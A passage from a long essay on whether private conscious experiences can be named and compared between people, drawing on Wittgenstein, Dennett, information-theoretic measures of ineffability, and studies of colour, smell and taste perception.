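The beetle in the box comes a little later in the book. Everyone has a box and calls whatever is in it a "beetle", but nobody can look into anyone else's. The boxes might all contain different things, and some might be empty. If people still have a use for the word "beetle", they are not using it to name what is in the box, and the contents are irrelevant to that use. Pain is meant to be the parallel. If we think of "pain" as the name of a hidden object, that object has no role in how people use the word.

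The beetle concerns a shared word and the diary concerns one person's sign, so it is possible to accept what Wittgenstein says about the beetle and reject what he says about the diary. Kleiner's position is close to this. He accepts that the word "green" cannot pick out the same quale in Ana and in Ben, but he insists that there is a fact about which quale Ana has, and that science can properly ask which one it is. Dennett (1988), by contrast, argues in *Quining Qualia* that there are no qualia at all. He thinks Wittgenstein was hedging when he said that the private sensation is "not a something, but not a nothing either".

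### What the diarist lacks

Readers disagree about what goes wrong for the diarist. Many early commentators thought the problem was her memory, because she might start to call a different sensation "S" and nothing would alert her. Critics replied that memory for public words is also fallible, so the argument, if it worked, would rule out public language too. They said that a standard can be fallible, so it should be enough if the diarist mostly remembers correctly.

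The philosopher Anthony Kenny pointed out that Wittgenstein was worried about whether the diarist remembers what "S" means, not whether she always applies it correctly. On the interpretation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on private language, even that assumes too much, because she never established a meaning that she could remember or forget. Suppose that she writes "S" again on Tuesday. If "S" means the sensation she has then, her entry can't be false, so it records nothing. If it means the sensation she named on Monday, then Monday's ceremony must already have fixed a way of using the sign, which is the point in dispute. Her memory of Monday can't supply the missing meaning, and Wittgenstein compares relying on it to buying several copies of the same morning paper to make sure that what it says is true.

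Law (2025), in *A Short Introduction to Wittgenstein’s Private Language Argument*, rejects three other readings. One, from Hans-Johann Glock, is that a rule nobody could use to check an application is not a rule. Law's counterexample is a prisoner in solitary confinement who writes "!" in his diary on days when he sees a rat. After some weeks he wonders whether "!" meant a rat or no rat. He has no note to consult and nobody to ask. Still, if he carries on using it for rats, he is using it correctly. Law says he needs to be reliable, and that he can be reliable without being able to check.

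The prisoner example does show that a sign can have a correct use that its user can't check. But there is a fact about whether the rat was there, whatever the prisoner thinks. To extend the example to "S", you have to assume that there is also a fact about whether today's sensation is of the same kind as Monday's, whatever the diarist thinks. Someone who already believes in qualia will find this obvious, but Wittgenstein's followers will say that it is what they are questioning.

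On Marie McGinn's reading, the diarist lacks what Wittgenstein calls stage-setting. If I point at a pencil and say "tove", I might mean pencils, the colour yellow or things made of wood, and only a language with categories such as colour and material can settle which. Attending to a sensation is ambiguous in the same way, since the diarist could be naming its intensity, its location or its type. Law replies that public language can't have begun with pointing either, for the same reason, so it must have begun in some other way. He sees no reason why one person couldn't begin a private language in that way too.

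Peter Hacker argues that the diarist's check is circular. To compare today's sensation with her memory of S, she has to call up the right memory, and to do that she must already know what "S" means. But Wittgenstein himself denied that people need to compare a flower with a mental sample to see that it is red. Law asks why the diarist should need a sample if they don't.

Kripke thought the problem extended far beyond words for sensations. Someone's past additions are finite and fit many different rules, so nothing about her past settles that she meant addition by "plus". Kripke's Wittgenstein concludes that we can say she meant addition only because a community accepts the way she uses the word, and the diarist has no community. Chalmers replies that if this argument works, it works against all concepts and gives no special reason to doubt concepts of experience. He even thinks it has less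 force against them, since a quality the person is attending to could fix what the concept applies to. He also denies that a concept must be reusable, because a concept that someone forms a moment before dying can still be true of some things and false of others.

### Ana is not the diarist

Whichever reading is right, participants in experiments are in a much better position than the diarist. Ana has known the words "green", "same" and "experience" since childhood, so she already has the language she needs to name an experience. She can apply a public word to her own case, as in "I'll press the left key whenever I get that shimmering look". Wittgenstein had no objection to ordinary talk about sensations. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's interpretation, he held that the sensations people ordinarily talk about are not private in the relevant sense, because people express them.

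Wittgenstein also gave an example that bears closely on brain scanning. Suppose the diarist discovers that whenever she writes "S", a manometer shows her blood pressure rising. Her sign now has a use, since she can tell people that her blood pressure is rising without looking at the instrument. He argues that it no longer matters whether she has really identified the same sensation each time. As long as she thinks she has, and the pressure rises, her reports will be correct. For all anyone can tell from this use, "S" could just mean "my blood pressure is rising".

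The scanner is in the same position as the manometer. If a certain pattern of activity appears whenever Ana presses the left key, then the key has a public use, and the scientist can report a correlation between the pattern and the key. To report a correlation between the pattern and a quale, she has to assume that the same quale comes back each time and causes Ana to press the key. This is a natural explanation of Ana's consistency, and someone who accepts that people have qualia will think it the best one. But the correlation would be the same if Ana only judged, each time, that the look had come back.

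### Recognising an experience that comes back

Kleiner makes the necessary assumption an axiom: people can recognise, "to a certain extent", qualia they have had before. The taster who finds artificial strawberry identical to real strawberry has what Kleiner calls a subjective impression of identity. That impression is not enough for consistent labelling, because two experiences can seem the same without being the same.

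In a story by Dennett, Mr Chase and Mr Sanborn are tasters at Maxwell House, where their job is to keep the taste of the coffee constant. Both thought it was the best coffee in the world when they arrived about six years ago. Neither likes it now, but they give different explanations. Chase says that the coffee tastes just as it always did, but that he has become more sophisticated and no longer likes that taste. Sanborn says that his preferences haven't changed, but that the coffee no longer tastes to him as it used to. He thinks something must have gone wrong with his taste buds or some other part of his perceptual machinery, since the other tasters assure him that the coffee is the same. He notices no change from one day to the next.

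Either man could be mistaken. Chase's experience may have changed too gradually for him to notice, while his standards stayed the same. Sanborn may be misremembering, like someone who returns to a childhood classroom and finds the desks smaller than he remembers. Or each man's experience and standards may both have changed a little.

If Chase can't re-identify coffees, teas and wines in blind tastings a few minutes apart, nobody should trust his comparison across six years. If physiologists found a fault early in the pathway from Sanborn's taste buds, that would support Sanborn's account. Dennett argues that such tests can't settle the question. What Chase says and does depends on both the experience he has and how he reacts to it, and a test of behaviour shows only the combined result. It might reveal a large change in one factor, but it can't separate small changes in both.

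Brain evidence has a similar limit. Dennett imagines surgeons who rewire Chase's taste buds so that sugar tastes salty, salt tastes sour, and so on. Chase gradually adapts, until he passes every test as he did before the operation. Sugar may taste sweet to him again, or it may still taste the way salt used to, with his memories altered to match so that he notices nothing odd. Even if physiologists discovered that the adaptation took place in the process that compares present tastes with remembered ones, they couldn't choose between these possibilities without knowing whether the experience occurs before or after the comparison, and Chase couldn't tell them.

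Dennett takes this as a reason to drop qualia altogether. People were supposed to know their qualia directly, but Chase can tell whether his have stayed constant no better than he can tell whether he has a fever without a thermometer. Dennett describes his thought experiments as strengthening a "verificationist" argument, one that treats a difference nobody could detect as no difference at all. Someone who rejects verificationism can accept every detail of the story and still say that Chase's quale either changed or did not, even though Chase cannot know which.

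On Chalmers's account, Chase's ignorance is unsurprising. While Mary looks at the tomato, her new concept gets its content from the experience she is having. If she thinks "this quality is such-and-such" based on that one act of attention, she cannot be wrong. But the concept lasts only as long as the experience. When she looks away, she keeps what Chalmers calls a standing concept, which is usually coarser because people find it hard to identify an exact shade again later. Everyday judgements such as "I am having a red experience" apply a standing or public concept to a new experience, and Chalmers accepts that they can be false. For example, a person who expects to be burnt may mistake a cold touch for a hot one. Chase has only a standing concept to rely on when he compares today's cup with one he drank six years ago, and so does Ana when she labels the fortieth patch.

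Ana's task is easier than Chase's, because she has to keep her labels steady for an hour rather than six years, and can use broad categories such as "green". The scientist can partly test whether she does this by repeating the same lights in a random order and checking that Ana labels them the same way each time. If she does, her experience and her judgement have probably both been stable, unless one has shifted to compensate for the other, which the scientist would need some special reason to suspect within an hour. If Ana instead calls a light "green" at the start of the session and "blue" at the end, the scientist faces the coffee tasters' problem. Dennett allows that Chase can safely say that the relation between his sipping and his judging has changed. The scientist can likewise say that the relation between the light and Ana's judgement has changed, but she cannot tell from the labels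 alone whether the light came to look different or Ana moved the boundary between the two words.

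## Ineffability: what words leave out of an experience

Suppose Ana passes the scientist's test, giving the same lights the same labels throughout the session. The scientist can now rely on "green", but the word still leaves a lot out. Ana uses it for hundreds of lights that look different to her side by side, and she could not explain how any of them looks to someone who had never seen a colour. People use "ineffability" for both of these facts, and also for the fact that some languages have few words for some of the senses.

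### Three claims about ineffability

The strongest claim is that no description can convey the quality of an experience to someone who has never had one like it. According to Metzinger and Walde's *Commentary on Jakab's Ineffability of Qualia*, the philosopher Zoltan Jakab starts from this claim, and many people draw the same conclusion from Mary's black-and-white room. The claim has to be limited to unfamiliar kinds of experience. *Grounded Computation & Consciousness* (2024) points out that someone who knows cobalt blue and royal blue can easily imagine a shade between them. Jakab likewise allows that "imagine a blue triangle" works for a listener who already connects "blue" with a colour and "triangle" with a shape.

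It would be hard to collect evidence against this claim. Suppose a man blind from birth studied descriptions of red, gained his sight, and picked out red at the first attempt. He might have known how red would look, or he might have noticed which colour caught his eye and remembered reading that red does that. If he failed, that would prove little, because his visual system would have had no training. Jakab notes that people in this position cannot even perceive shapes at first.

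Metzinger and Walde take from the philosopher Diana Raffman the more modest claim that people can tell apart many more shades than they can remember. For example, people can see a difference between two neighbouring shades, turquoise34 and turquoise35, when they look at both together. If they see only one of them after a short break, they cannot say which it is. Raffman concludes that people can't speak about such a precise shade because they can't form a concept of it. Metzinger and Walde make an exception for pure red, yellow, green and blue, which people recognise when they see them again.

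Of the three claims, Raffman's matters most to a scientist who works with labels. Inventing more names would not help Ana, because she would forget which shade each one belonged to. Kleiner's assumption that people can recognise their qualia "to a certain extent" is compatible with this, but that extent limits how fine a label can be. Raffman's claim would be false if people could reliably say, after a delay, which of two neighbouring shades they had seen. Metzinger and Walde mention that learning to paint can refine a person's experience of colour, but this would not close the gap between discrimination and memory unless memory improved faster.

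The weakest claim concerns vocabulary. Most people can correctly name only about half of a set of everyday smells such as cinnamon and peanut butter, according to *Not All Flavor Expertise Is Equal*. A language whose speakers name smells easily and consistently would refute the claim that smell is ineffable in this sense. *Culture shapes how we describe facial expressions* quotes the linguist Charles Hockett's remark that languages differ less in what people can say than in what is easy to say. If he is right, speakers can close a gap in vocabulary by coining words, but new words would not help with the other two kinds of ineffability.

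### How much a name leaves out

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, offers a way to put a number on what a name leaves out. It measures information in bits, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Let *X* be the experience that Ana has on a trial and *W* the word she uses for it. The entropy H(*X*) is the average number of bits it takes to specify which experience she had. The mutual information I(*X*;*W*) is the average number of bits that the word supplies. The loss is the difference:

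H(*X*|*W*) = H(*X*) − I(*X*;*W*).

Suppose that Ana can see 1,024 shades and that the experimenter shows them equally often. Identifying the shade she is seeing takes ten yes-or-no questions, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰, so H(*X*) is 10 bits. If she has eight names and uses them equally often, hearing the name provides 3 of those bits, because 8 is 2³. That leaves 7 bits, or 128 shades that the name does not distinguish.

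This assumes that Ana always gives a shade the same name. If every shade instead fell between two names and she picked one at random, each name would cover 256 shades, and the loss would rise to 8 bits even though her vocabulary stayed the same size.

Finer reports reduce the loss. In *The spectral identity of foveal cones is preserved in hue perception*, three volunteers described flashes of light by dividing 100 per cent among red, green, blue, yellow and white in steps of 20. A pale teal might be 20 per cent blue, 20 per cent green and 60 per cent white. This method allows 126 descriptions. If Ana used them all equally often, about eight of her 1,024 shades would share each description, and the loss would fall to about 3 bits. In practice she would use fewer, since people do not normally see reddish greens.

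### Losses in memory, language and the listener

In *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023) use information loss to explain why experiences seem ineffable. They treat the richness of an experience as the amount of information in it, and its ineffability as the amount lost between the experience and a listener's understanding of it. In their model, information can be lost when the experience enters working memory, when the speaker puts it into words, and when the listener interprets those words.

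Ji and colleagues model working memory, the short-term memory from which people report, as a network that settles into one of a limited number of stable patterns of activity, called attractors. Many different courses of neural activity end in the same attractor, much as a ball can start from many places and roll to the bottom of the same bowl. If only the attractor is available to speech and long-term memory, the differences between those courses can't be reported or remembered later.

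Ji and colleagues apply this to George Sperling's 1960 experiment. People saw a grid of letters for a moment, and then the experimenter signalled which row to report. They could usually name the letters in whichever row was signalled, about four of them, but afterwards they could not name the rest. They still insisted that they had seen more. In the model, the attractor contains the signalled row, a summary of the whole grid, and an estimate of how much the summary omits. People could then be right that they saw more than they can report.

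Putting the contents of working memory into words cannot restore what working memory has already dropped. If *A* stands for those contents,

H(*X*|*W*) ≥ H(*X*|*A*).

Putting an experience into words usually loses a lot of additional information. A message of *n* characters from a 256-character alphabet carries at most 8*n* bits, whereas a brain state depends on the activity of up to about 100 billion neurons. Someone who says she saw a fat cat leaves out its colour, its size and how it was sitting.

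The listener then has to reconstruct the experience using her own brain. Ji and colleagues prove that the more her brain differs from the speaker's, the higher the upper limit on what she loses. This fits the common impression that people who resemble us understand our experiences better. When someone describes red to a person blind from birth, their brains may differ so much that the listener's is almost no help in reconstructing the experience.

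The paper contains no new data, and an upper limit shows only that the loss could be large. How much is lost in working memory also depends on whether the fleeting activity before the attractor is conscious, which Ji and colleagues leave open. If Ana's experience consists only of the attractor, working memory loses none of it, and the losses begin with language.

### How well people put their senses into words

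Writers since Aristotle have ranked sight and hearing above the other senses, which suggests that people everywhere should find colours easy to describe and smells hard. *Differential coding of perception in the world's languages* (Majid, Roberts and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 313 speakers of 20 languages, including three sign languages. Fieldworkers asked them to name 80 colours, 20 shapes, 20 sounds (except for users of the sign languages), 10 textures, five tastes and a set of scratch-and-sniff odours, and collected 44,091 descriptions.

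Majid and colleagues measured how consistently speakers of a language described the same thing. Their index is the probability that two of the descriptions, picked at random, are the same:

*D* = Σ *n*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1),

where *N* is the total number of descriptions and *n*ᵢ is the number of times that people gave description *i*. In an example from Quartz's *How well you can identify colors, sounds, and tastes*, Majid imagines nine people describing a shade of green. Seven say "green", one says "teal" and one says "moss-colored". The index is then (7 × 6) / (9 × 8), or about 0.58.

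The 20 languages produced 13 different orders of the senses. None matched the predicted order of sight, hearing, touch, taste and smell, though English came closest. Speakers of Farsi and Lao agreed completely on how to name each taste, while users of British Sign Language struggled. On average, colour and taste were the easiest to describe consistently and smell was the hardest. But in Umpila, spoken by hunter-gatherers in Australia, smell scored highest and shape lowest. The average score for smell was 0.31 among hunter-gatherers and 0.10 among everyone else.

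Umpila was the only hunter-gatherer language in the sample, so the study can't separate the effect of this way of life from other features of the community. However, an earlier study found that the Jahai, hunter-gatherers on the Malay Peninsula, describe smells as easily as colours. These results are strong evidence against the idea that smell is beyond words for all humans, but most languages may still name smells poorly.

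People can agree on a word that conveys little. If everyone in a village called every smell "strong", *D* would be 1, but the word would carry no information about which smell they meant. People can also recognise smells that they cannot name. *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting* cites a finding that children could name only 15 per cent of hazardous smells but identify 79 per cent.

Another way to find out what words omit is to compare people's descriptions with their visual judgements. Liao, Sawayama and Xiao (2024), in *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception*, used AI models to generate realistic pictures of materials, including some that fell between familiar categories. Participants judged how similar the materials looked and also described them in their own words. The two sets of results showed a "moderate but significant correlation", so the descriptions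 evidently captured part of how the materials looked. Some of the remaining mismatch may be due to noise in either task, so we can't assume that all of it is ineffable.

*Perceiving material qualities from moving contours* reports a much higher correlation, 0.81, between similarity judgements and ratings. Participants in that experiment rated five properties that the experimenters had chosen, instead of finding their own words. People may be better at applying a suitable word than at thinking of one, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

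Words can also call up experiences without describing them. In *Assessing the representational structure of softness activated by words*, 132 people read the names of materials and rated them on sensory adjectives. Their ratings were structured similarly to those of people who had touched or looked at the materials. The readers had presumably handled most of these materials before, so the names reminded them of how the materials felt. A name would have conveyed little of that feeling to someone who had never handled the material.

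### Naming and matching a new colour

An experience is harder to describe when it is new. Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, produced a colour that probably nobody had seen before. Human colour vision depends on three types of cone cell in the retina, called L, M and S because they respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths. Any natural light that stimulates M cones also stimulates L or S cones. Fong and colleagues mapped between 1,000 and 2,000 cones in each participant's eye, tracked the eye's movements, and aimed about 100,000 laser pulses a second at individual cells. They gave the name "olo" to the colour that stimulating only M cones would produce. In practice, only about a third of the light that the cones absorbed went to the intended cell.

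Five participants made 222 colour matches for olo and other colours. In each trial, the test colour alternated with an adjustable one in the same small square, and the participant adjusted the lights until the two looked the same. Every participant had to add white light to olo to match it with light of nearly a single wavelength, which is as saturated as natural colours get. The matching wavelengths were between 501 and 512 nanometres. On control trials, mixed in at random, the light landed two cones away from its targets, and the participants saw the laser's ordinary colour.

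Participants volunteered names for olo such as "teal", "green", "blue-greenish" and "green, a little blue". People use the same words for ordinary colours, so a scientist could not have known from the names alone that olo was new. Participants also rated its saturation as 4 out of 4, compared with an average of 2.9 for the nearly single-wavelength lights. The matches were the most informative, because they specified which light came closest to olo and how much white the participant had to add. Anyone with normal colour vision can look at that light and know that olo is a more saturated version of it.

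According to Fox 5 DC's *What is 'olo'?*, the experiment was small, and some vision experts doubt that olo is a new colour in the way red or blue would be.

Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists say they've discovered a new color* quotes a comparison to help people imagine olo. Someone who has only ever seen pale pinks meets a colleague wearing the most intense pink imaginable, which people call "red". This conveys how olo is related to teal, and some readers may be able to extrapolate from there. Researchers could test whether they succeed by asking people to read the description, imagine olo, and then look through the apparatus and say whether it was what they expected. If most said yes, descriptions could take people slightly beyond the colours they know, though they could not give anyone a first colour.

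### Would a perfect code convey the quality?

For Dennett, ineffability is just richness of information. In *Quining Qualia*, he recalls how the spy ring around Julius Rosenberg tore a Jell-O box in two so that agents who had never met could identify each other by fitting the pieces together. The torn edge was so irregular that a description detailed enough to let a forger copy it would have been too long to be useful. The practical way to describe one piece's shape was to hold up the other and say "the shape that fits this". Dennett thinks that people refer to their experiences in the same way, as whatever property their own senses are responding to.

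He also argues that people can learn to describe what once seemed indescribable. If you pluck the low string of a guitar, the note may seem to have no parts. If you then touch the string lightly halfway along while it sounds, you hear one of its harmonics alone. When you pluck the open string again, you can pick out that harmonic in the note.

*Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) takes a view close to Dennett's. It attributes the feeling of ineffability to the gap between the tens of megabits per second that pass through the optic nerve and the few hundred bits per second that people can consciously report.

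Jakab's explanation is almost the opposite. He thinks that a description can convey how the parts of an experience fit together, but that pure red has no parts and so contains too little to describe. A busy street contains far more visual information than a plain red wall, so if richness were the whole problem, the wall should be easier to convey. Yet the red of the wall seems just as hard to explain to someone who has never seen colour as anything in the street. Dennett could reply that seeing red is not simple either, because it sets off many reactions and associations. Ji and colleagues, for instance, mention that most people find red warm and aggressive. But Dennett would then have to say that someone who learned the complete list of these reactions and associations would be missing nothing, which many people find hard to believe.

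Metzinger and Walde accept Jakab's claim that red is ineffable but not his reason for it. Suppose red consisted of simpler experiences, as orange seems to consist of red and yellow. A description could convey how the simpler experiences were arranged, but the listener would still need to know what each was like. If those experiences had parts too, the same problem would arise again, and no finite number of steps would solve it.

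Metzinger and Walde also deny that colours are independent building blocks of experience. When uniform coloured light fills a person's whole field of view, the colour fades. In one experiment, 80 per cent of reports after three minutes described a field with no colour. In another, 5 of 16 observers stopped seeing anything. Metzinger and Walde conclude that people experience colours only as aspects of a larger scene.

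A lossless code would help decide between these views. Suppose each of the 1,024 shades has its own number. If Raffman is right, Ana could not apply the numbers from memory, but she could with a numbered colour chart beside her. H(*X*|*W*) would then be zero. Now suppose a man blind from birth hears the numbers and has learned which shades resemble which. He would know exactly which shade Ana was seeing, but not how it looked. H(*X*|*W*) therefore reflects how well a listener can pick out one experience from a set, not whether he knows what any of them is like.

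The result also depends on the set of experiences being compared. The Tübingen experiment used three colours, and if we ignore brightness, the words "red", "green" and "yellow" were enough to distinguish them all, so by this measure red was perfectly expressible in that experiment. Swapping all of Ben's colour experiences around would not change the loss, as long as different experiences remained different.

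Ji and colleagues recognise part of this problem. If Bob thought of Beethoven whenever Alice talked about tennis, the loss would be low, even though they would be thinking about different things. Ji and colleagues therefore prefer Kolmogorov complexity for communication between people. Here it means the length of the shortest computer program that could reconstruct the speaker's experience from her words or from the experience they produce in the listener. By this standard a bare number is a poor description, because the program must also contain the key that links numbers to experiences.

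Ji and colleagues conclude that experiences are describable in principle, even to a listener with no relevant background. But they assume that an experience can take the form of a list of numbers, which a long enough message can always spell out. A blind man could receive the whole list and still not see red. Ji and colleagues emphasise that knowing how a brain should respond to red does not make someone's own brain respond that way, so they accept, in effect, that a description alone would not give him the experience. They attribute this to a physical difference between brains, whereas Jackson once took it as evidence that some facts are not physical.

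A scientist can identify which of Ana's experiences occurred without sharing it, as long as the code she uses to report them is fine enough. It is harder to establish what the code words mean, because Ana matches each one to a shade as she sees it, while the scientist matches it to a light on the chart. Applying the Kolmogorov measure to Ana and Ben would require writing both people's experiences in the same system of numbers, and nobody knows how to do that.

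## Privacy: comparing experiences between people

Even a perfect code for Ana's experiences would not show whether Ben has the same ones, because neither can inspect the experiences to which the other attaches the code words. Kleiner calls a feature collatable if people have a reasonable way to compare it, and non-collatable otherwise. A feature can be non-collatable even if each person recognises it reliably. Awe is one of his examples. People report it, and some could name several varieties, but nobody has a procedure for establishing that one person's awe is the same as another's.

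### Why privacy and ineffability prevent comparison

To find out whether Ana and Ben share a feature, somebody has to identify it in both of them. If it is private, Ana can identify it only in herself and Ben only in himself, so nobody can match the two. If it is ineffable, neither can tell the other which feature they mean. Either property therefore makes the feature non-collatable.

Both inferences depend on how strictly one reads "private" and "ineffable". Privacy prevents comparison only if the feature doesn't vary reliably with anything other people can observe or hear about. Ineffability prevents it only while people have to compare by talking. Whether a feature is collatable therefore depends partly on the methods people have, and could change.

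Kleiner doubts that brain science will simply supply the missing method for comparing experiences between people. To test a theory about which brain activity goes with a particular kind of awe, researchers would have to study several people and know beforehand whether they were having the same kind.

### What Ana and Ben have in common

Ana and Ben see the same light, use the same word for it and probably show similar activity in the visual cortex. A scientist needs a further premise to conclude from any of this that green looks the same to both of them.

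To compare people's experiences using the word "green", a researcher has to assume that people who learned the word from the same examples also have the same quale when they use it, but calibration cannot ensure this.

For the light, she has to assume that the same wavelengths produce the same experience in everyone with normal colour vision. This is false for exact shades even by people's own reports, since they disagree about which wavelength looks purely green. She could limit the assumption to broad colour categories, but she couldn't directly check that version.

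Brain activity looks more promising, because many scientists and philosophers accept that two people in exactly the same brain state would have the same experience. But Ana's and Ben's brains are never in exactly the same state, so the scientist needs to know which differences between their brains matter to how green looks. That is much of what she hoped to learn by searching for the neural correlate.

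It is still reasonable to guess that Ana and Ben have similar experiences, because they belong to the same species, have similar eyes and brains, and behave alike wherever anyone has looked. A hidden difference would need some explanation. But this is an argument by analogy, and nobody has ever confirmed its conclusion for any two people.

### Swapped colours

In the seventeenth century, John Locke imagined that a violet gave one man the idea that a marigold gave another, and the reverse. Both men would call violets blue and marigolds yellow, and could sort flowers equally well. Hirstein (2008), in *Mindmelding*, quotes Locke's reason for thinking that nobody could detect the difference: "one man's mind could not pass into another man's body". Locke nevertheless guessed that people's ideas were mostly alike.

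Philosophers call this the inverted spectrum, and use it to argue against functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role between stimuli, other mental states and behaviour:

1. Two people could have the same functional organisation while their colour experiences were swapped.
2. If functionalism were true, this would be impossible.
3. So functionalism is false.

Some philosophers go further and claim that two physically identical people could differ in this way, which would refute physicalism as well. An experimenter has to worry about the weaker possibility that a swap is compatible with all the evidence she can collect.

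Functionalists usually reject the first premise, arguing that being able to imagine such a pair does not show that one could exist. Others reply that a swap would disrupt the similarities between colours and so be detectable.

In 1996 the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin used a genetic model of colour blindness to propose that some real people might have their experiences of red and green swapped. In one kind of red-green colour blindness, the L cones contain the pigment that belongs in M cones, and in another, the M cones contain the L pigment. If men can inherit the two defects independently, a few should inherit both, and their cones would have exchanged pigments. The model predicts this in about 14 men in 10,000. Their vision is called "pseudonormal" because they would tell red from green as well as anyone. But if the nerves from each cone kept their usual connections, a tomato would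 set off the signals that a leaf sets off in other people. Such a man might see tomatoes as green, and would always have called that experience "red".

Nida-Rümelin argued that a philosophical theory should not rule out in advance a hypothesis that colour scientists take seriously, and functionalism seems to do this. She did not claim to know that the hypothesis is true.

Later biological findings are less favourable to her case. L and M cones appear to be much the same apart from their pigment, so there may be no further fact that makes a cone containing M pigment "really" an L cone. The nervous system would then have to distinguish the cones by their signals, and it seems able to do something like this. In 2009 researchers gave adult colour-blind monkeys the gene for a missing pigment, and the monkeys began to tell red from green although their visual systems had developed without that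 pigment.

A functionalist could also accept that the man's wiring is unusual but deny that it changes what he sees. If later stages of his visual system treat the signal the way other people's treat the signal for red, then on this view he sees red. Finding a pseudonormal man would not settle the matter. A geneticist could show that his pigments were exchanged, but to conclude that his colours were swapped, the geneticist would have to assume that similar nerve signals produce similar experiences in different people. The same assumption supports the view that Ana and Ben see the same green.

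### When "very strong" means different things

Researchers have made more progress comparing the intensity of people's experiences than comparing their quality. Much of this work concerns PROP, a compound that tastes intensely bitter to some people and of almost nothing to others. The psychologist Linda Bartoshuk found that some of the people who taste it, whom she called supertasters, also get stronger sensations from salt, sugar, chilli and fat. They tend to have more fungiform papillae, the small structures on the tongue that hold taste buds.

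Suppose Ana is a supertaster and Ben a nontaster, and both call a drink "very strong". Bartoshuk, Duffy and colleagues (2004), in *Valid across-group comparisons with labeled scales*, compare such labels to marks on an elastic ruler. The ruler stretches to fit whatever people are judging, so a very strong rose scent is weaker than a very strong headache. It also stretches to fit the person. Ana has experienced more intense tastes than Ben, so her "very strong" refers to a more intense taste than his.

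*Modern Psychophysics and the Assessment of Human Oral Sensation* (Snyder, Prescott and Bartoshuk, 2006) describes three errors an experimenter can make by overlooking this. The table illustrates them with invented numbers. It assumes that "very strong" means an intensity of 20 for nontasters and 30 for supertasters, and that people rate each drink as a percentage of "very strong".

| Drink | Intensity for nontasters | Intensity for supertasters | Nontasters' rating | Supertasters' rating | Effect on the comparison |
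|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 24 | 50% | 80% | The difference shrinks |
| B | 10 | 15 | 50% | 50% | The difference disappears |
| C | 10 | 12 | 50% | 40% | The difference reverses |

*Comparing Sensory Experiences Across Individuals* (Bartoshuk, 2000) describes an experiment in which this last error occurred. Every participant had to place the bitterness of one quinine solution at the top of a 150-millimetre line. Participants who could not taste PROP appeared to find potassium chloride more bitter than the tasters did. Bartoshuk's explanation is that both substances taste more bitter to tasters, but the difference is larger for quinine, so fixing quinine at the same point for everyone lowered the tasters' other ratings.

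Magnitude matching avoids the labels by comparing taste with another sense, usually hearing. One version works as follows:

1. Each participant rates the strength of tastes and the loudness of tones with numbers, giving a sensation twice the number if it is twice as strong.
2. The experimenter divides each person's taste ratings by that person's rating of a standard tone.
3. She compares the averages of these ratios between groups.

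The division removes people's habits with numbers. Let *t* be the intensity of a taste for Ana, *s* the loudness of the tone for her, and *k* a factor that reflects whether she favours large or small numbers. Then her ratings are *kt* and *ks*, and

*kt* / *ks* = *t* / *s*.

If the tone is equally loud to both groups on average, the ratio between the groups' results equals the ratio between their taste intensities. For example, if both groups rate the tone as 10, but the first rates a bitter compound as 40 and the second rates it as 20, the compound tastes twice as bitter to the first group.

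In a second version, participants adjust a tone until it seems as loud as the taste is strong. The Association for Psychological Science's *Measuring Magnitude* describes a cola experiment. On an ordinary sweetness scale, supertasters and other people all chose a point slightly above the middle. When they matched the sweetness to a tone, supertasters set it to 90 decibels and the others to 80. An increase of 10 decibels roughly doubles loudness, so the cola seems to have tasted about twice as sweet to the supertasters.

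This conclusion rests on the assumption that hearing does not vary systematically with taste. A similar assumption failed in Bartoshuk's laboratory, which first used the saltiness of salt water as the standard because the researchers thought it was unrelated to the ability to taste bitter compounds such as PROP. An early check against tones seemed to confirm this. But the participants had tasted PROP in the same session, and its bitterness had probably made the tones sound louder to tasters, which hid the difference. When the researchers presented PROP last, salt tasted saltier to supertasters. Using salt as the standard had therefore led them to underestimate how much the groups differed.

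In a second method, Bartoshuk and colleagues had 100 people rate tastes and tones on a scale whose top label was "strongest imaginable sensation of any kind", so that the top of the scale no longer depended on taste alone. The results resembled those from magnitude matching. For this method, the researchers had to assume that the top label means the same, on average, to each group. Bartoshuk argues that when two methods with different assumptions agree, both assumptions become more credible.

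There is some contrary evidence. *The Relationships Between Common Measurements of Taste Function* found that people who rated PROP as more bitter on this scale also rated hand-held weights as heavier, with a correlation of 0.46. The researchers attributed this to personal habits in using the scale, since bitterness should be unrelated to weight. If tasters really felt the weights as heavier, correcting for those habits would remove part of a real difference.

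Magnitude matching also can't reveal a difference that affects all the senses equally. If every sensation were twice as intense for Ana as for Ben, *t* and *s* would both double and their ratio would stay the same. The method can't settle a comparison between two individuals either. If Ana sets the tone 10 decibels higher than Ben does, the cola may taste sweeter to her or the tone may sound quieter to her. Averaging over groups helps only because such differences in hearing should cancel out. On that plausible assumption, researchers can compare the relative intensity of taste between groups, but the method doesn't show whether sweetness has the same quality for everyone.

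### Pain ratings and brain scans

Patients rate their pain on similar scales, and there the same problem has more serious consequences. In 2003 Robert Coghill, John McHaffie and Ye-Fen Yen tested whether people who give higher ratings really feel more pain. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, they heated a small patch of skin on the legs of 17 healthy volunteers to 120 °F (about 49 °C) while scanning their brains. The ratings varied widely, and volunteers who gave high ratings showed more activity in the primary somatosensory cortex, the anterior cingulate cortex and the prefrontal cortex. The thalamus, which relays signals from the body to the cortex, did not show this difference. In Wake Forest's *Brain Imaging Confirms That People Feel Pain Differently* (2003), Coghill suggested that the spinal cord handles the incoming signal in much the same way in everyone, and that people's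 experiences start to differ once the brain becomes involved.

The title overstates the evidence. Treating the scans as confirmation of the ratings requires assuming that people with more activity in these regions feel more pain than people with less. The main reason to believe this would be a correlation between activity and ratings, but the ratings were what needed confirming. Still, a correlation with activity in sensory regions would be surprising if the ratings reflected only people's habits in using numbers.

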